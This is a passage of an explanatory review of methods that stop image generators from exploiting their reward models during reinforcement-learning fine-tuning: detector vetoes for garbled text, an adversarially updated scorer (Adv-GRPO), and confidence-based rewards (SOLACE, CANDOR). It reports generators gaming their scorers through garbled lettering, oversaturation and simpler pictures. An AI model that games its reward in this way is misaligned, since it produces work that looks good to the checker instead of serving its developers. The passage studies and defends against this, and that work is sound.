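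They wrote one detector for text errors and another for excess photorealism. The text detector checks each picture for garbled or needlessly repeated lettering. Excess photorealism is harder to judge from a single picture, so the second detector compares the picture with the base model's picture for the same prompt to determine which is more photorealistic. It runs only when the prompt calls for a style other than photography.

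The obvious way to use a detector is to add its verdict to the reward. Ban and colleagues used it as a veto instead. Let $z$ be the picture's preference score, measured in standard deviations above or below the batch average, and let $v$ be 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. The corrected score is

$$\bar z=z-v\,\max(z,0).$$

If a picture contains garbled text and has a preference advantage of $+1.2$, the veto reduces its score to $1.2-1.2=0$. If its preference advantage is $-0.5$, the score stays at $-0.5$ because the veto only removes positive advantages. Without an exploit, the scores would remain $+1.2$ and $-0.5$.

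Under the veto, a picture can never score higher than its preference score, so a clean picture gets no bonus for being clean. If passing the detector added to the reward instead, a dull picture with a preference score of $-0.5$ would earn credit merely for passing. The model could then gain by making pictures that pass easily, for instance by leaving out lettering even on a shop sign.

The veto does not prevent all exploitation. A picture with garbled text that the detector misses keeps its full $+1.2$, so training still reinforces exploits that escape detection. The veto also removes only the preference advantage. The total reward is an equally weighted sum of the corrected preference score and the two normalised checklist scores, so a vetoed picture that does well on the checklists can still score above its group's average. If a picture's preference score is already below average, the veto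 adds no further penalty for garbled text.

### What each part contributed

The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained version of FLUX.2-dev won against the base model, with Gemini as the judge. The margin of error is about 2.5 points.

| Reward | With the Arena preference model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 51% | 46% |
| Preference and faithfulness checklist | 59% | 58% |
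| The same, plus gated absence checklist | 64% | 58% |
| The same, plus veto | 63% | 57% |
| Average of the last two models | 66% | 63% |

The veto shifted the wins towards faithfulness and clean text and away from composition and style, without raising the overall win rate. The two models also failed on mostly different prompts. One clearly lost to the base model on 204 prompts and the other on 234, with only 92 in common. Ban and colleagues therefore averaged the weight changes from the two runs, and the resulting model beat both.

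They also varied one design choice at a time.

| Choice | Arena: alternative | Arena: adopted | PickScore: alternative | PickScore: adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence checklist on strict prompts only, instead of all | 60.5% | 64.2% | 52.0% | 58.1% |
| Detectors only where relevant, instead of always | 55.9% | 63.5% | 57.0% | 57.1% |
| Veto, instead of an added reward | 52.6% | 63.5% | 41.9% | 57.1% |
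| Averaging two recipes, instead of two checkpoints of one | 64.4% | 66.0% | 56.1% | 62.6% |

The veto made the largest difference. Adding the detector verdicts to the reward instead of using them as a veto lowered performance by 11 points with the Arena model and 15 with PickScore, which strongly supports giving no credit to clean pictures. Restricting the detectors to relevant prompts made a difference with only one of the two preference models.

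More preference data also helped, with diminishing returns. Without the veto, the win rate was 54% with a preference model trained on about 10,000 votes, 61% with one trained on 100,000, and 64% with the full model. Combining existing rewards was much less successful. The recipe published with DiffusionNFT, which combines PickScore, HPSv2, CLIPScore, GenEval and a text reward in stages, won only 29% of comparisons on these prompts.

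People then judged the pictures in blind votes on Arena. The base FLUX.2-dev rated $1132.8\pm14$ and the final model $1202\pm13$. The gain is about 69 points, give or take 19 if the two errors are independent, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The model trained without the veto reached 1190.3, so most of the gain came from the preference model and the checklists. The last 12 points are within the margin of error. Ban and colleagues didn't enter the model trained with the veto alone, so the votes don't measure what the veto contributed.

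The same recipe without the veto raised Ideogram-4's score from $1204\pm4$ to $1224\pm13$. That run needed an extra reward for lettering because training had damaged the model's ability to render text. Training on the preference reward alone did far worse on Ideogram-4 than on FLUX.2-dev, winning 27% of automatic comparisons.

These are the best results from human voters for any reward repair, but they are less independent than most Arena ratings. All six researchers list an affiliation with Arena Intelligence, the company that runs the site, and the preference model was trained on votes from the same site, so it may share the voters' biases. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, again scored by an automatic judge, the full set of checklists won 56.3% of comparisons, against 55.6% without the absence checklist. The averaged model still won 60.1%. Each result comes from a single training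 run.

### A scorer that learns from reference pictures

If a preference model stays fixed, a generator can keep learning to exploit its weaknesses throughout training. *The Image as Its Own Reward* proposes Adv-GRPO, which updates the scoring model during training. The method is based on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures and another learns to tell them from real ones.

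The method needs reference pictures of the kind the developer wants. The experiments used eight per prompt, made by Qwen-Image, a stronger generator than the Stable Diffusion 3 model being trained. The reward starts as PickScore and stays unchanged as long as the references score higher on average than the model's new pictures. Once the new pictures' average is higher, the program treats this as a sign of exploitation and retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image network to score the references higher.

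For example, if the generator has learned to oversaturate its colours, the retrained scorer penalises the oversaturation because it distinguishes the generated pictures from the references, so nobody has to notice the problem or write a question about it.

Adv-GRPO reached a PickScore of 22.78, close to Flow-GRPO's 22.82, and people preferred its image quality in 70% of comparisons. Twelve evaluators judged images from 100 prompts for each kind of reward. Because the two models' scores were nearly equal, this preference is good evidence that the reward did less damage to image quality under Adv-GRPO. Optimising for PickScore still tended to lower image quality compared with the untrained model.

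A text-recognition model can't learn from references in this way, so for text rendering the method adds a second reward for similarity to the reference image. Text accuracy was 0.91 with or without this reward, and people preferred the aesthetics of the version with it 85% of the time.

The main comparisons appear to use Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, which is a fairly weak baseline. A separate test with a penalty gave a PickScore of 21.84 and a text accuracy of only 0.80. That penalty was probably too strong, because Liu and colleagues lost almost nothing on either reward with a penalty they had tuned on a related model.

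A third version drops PickScore. It adds a small classifier to DINO, a vision network trained on images without captions, and trains the classifier to distinguish reference images from generated ones, using both the whole picture and small patches. People preferred the resulting pictures to the original model's for aesthetics 72% of the time. GenEval rose from 0.61 to 0.69 and text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69. These gains are far smaller than those from training directly on the two scores, but there was no sign of a collapse elsewhere.

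The weakness of all these versions is that the generator learns to match the references, including traits the developer may not want. If Qwen-Image draws a certain kind of smooth face, the scorer will treat smooth faces as correct. When the references were anime or science-fiction pictures, the generator adopted those styles, which is useful only if the developer wanted them.

### Rewarding the generator's own confidence

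Some researchers have tried to do without an outside scorer. In one method, SOLACE, the generator adds noise to one of its finished pictures and then estimates what noise was added. SOLACE treats a small error as a sign of confidence and rewards it, on the assumption that a model is more confident about pictures that follow the prompt.

*CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested that assumption on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by generating 16 pictures for each prompt and comparing the model's confidence with the size of the PNG file, a rough measure of complexity. Among pictures for the same prompt, the correlation was about $-0.75$, so the model tended to be more confident about simpler pictures. Given a better and a worse picture for the same GenEval prompt, it was more confident about the better one 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

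Training on this confidence had the effect expected of a reward for small files. Average PNG size on GenEval prompts fell from 334 to 213 KiB, the GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.47, and text accuracy from 0.63 to 0.45. The public SOLACE model was trained with almost the same reported settings but scored about the same as the base model. The reason for the difference is unclear.

CANDOR's remedy resembles TextNorm's, with an empty prompt in place of the altered ones. If $E(c)$ is the model's error when it sees the prompt and $E(\varnothing)$ its error without one, the reward is based on

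$$D=\log E(\varnothing)-\log E(c).$$

A plain picture might have an error of 0.10 without the prompt and 0.09 with it, while a detailed picture might have an error of 0.40 without the prompt and 0.32 with it. Raw confidence is higher for the plain picture because 0.09 is the smaller error. The log-ratios are 0.11 for the plain picture and 0.22 for the detailed one, so $D$ is higher for the detailed picture, where the prompt reduced the error by a larger proportion. If a picture's complexity multiplies both of its errors by the same factor, that factor cancels in the log-ratio.

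On real samples, $D$ had almost no correlation with file size and ranked the better picture higher in 60% of GenEval pairs and 63% of text-rendering pairs. This signal is weak, but random errors partly cancel over thousands of groups. After training on text-rendering prompts, text accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.70 and ImageReward from 0.91 to 1.09. Using a text reader directly as the reward had raised text accuracy to 0.92 in the same kind of model.

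The model could exploit this reward by getting worse at predicting noise without a prompt, which would raise $D$. Lee and colleagues found that the error without a prompt had instead fallen slightly. They also tried simply strengthening classifier-free guidance, which uses the same two predictions, but text accuracy rose no higher than 0.64.

CANDOR can also be added after other training. It raised PickScore and ImageReward for three models already trained with Flow-GRPO, though the GenEval score of the model trained on GenEval fell from 0.94 to 0.92. All the ratings come from automatic scorers on a single base model. These scorers rate images one at a time, so they don't measure whether variety fell, as it does under stronger guidance.

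### Exploits nobody has seen yet

A critic could object that detectors only catch exploits somebody has already found. Ban and colleagues wrote theirs after looking through a finished model's failures, and a question about garbled text would not stop the next run from producing a different flaw, such as duplicated hands. The wooden horse, for example, appeared only after they had added a checklist to solve an earlier problem.

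An exploit has to become common to do much harm, and common exploits are easy to find. An exploit that accounted for 1% of failures would have about an 87% chance of appearing at least once among 205 failures. But it would appear only about twice, and somebody would still have to recognise it as a pattern. Developers could repeat the cycle of training, inspecting and adding detectors until no new exploits appear. Ban and colleagues went through the cycle once, so it is unknown whether new exploits replaced the two they blocked.

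Inspecting pictures one at a time would also miss a loss of variety. In this study, the preference model, the checklist judge and the detectors all use Qwen3.6-27B, so a fault that this model fails to detect could pass all three.

Methods that don't depend on a list of known exploits avoid this objection but have narrower effects or other drawbacks. TextNorm removes images' general appeal from the score, whatever form it takes, but then does not protect that appeal. Flattening deals only with narrow peaks in the reward. Adv-GRPO comes closest to a general answer because any consistent difference from the reference images can count against the generator, but this applies even when the difference is an improvement. It also starts retraining PickScore only when the generated images' average score passes that of the references, by which time some exploits may already be established.

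A set of detectors therefore doesn't make a reward safe, but detectors are still worth using. Garbled text and unwanted photorealism are real faults, and vetoing them does little harm when the veto applies only to prompts where they matter. A developer who relies on detectors still needs a safeguard that doesn't require knowing the exploit in advance, such as a KL penalty, and people to look at the pictures.
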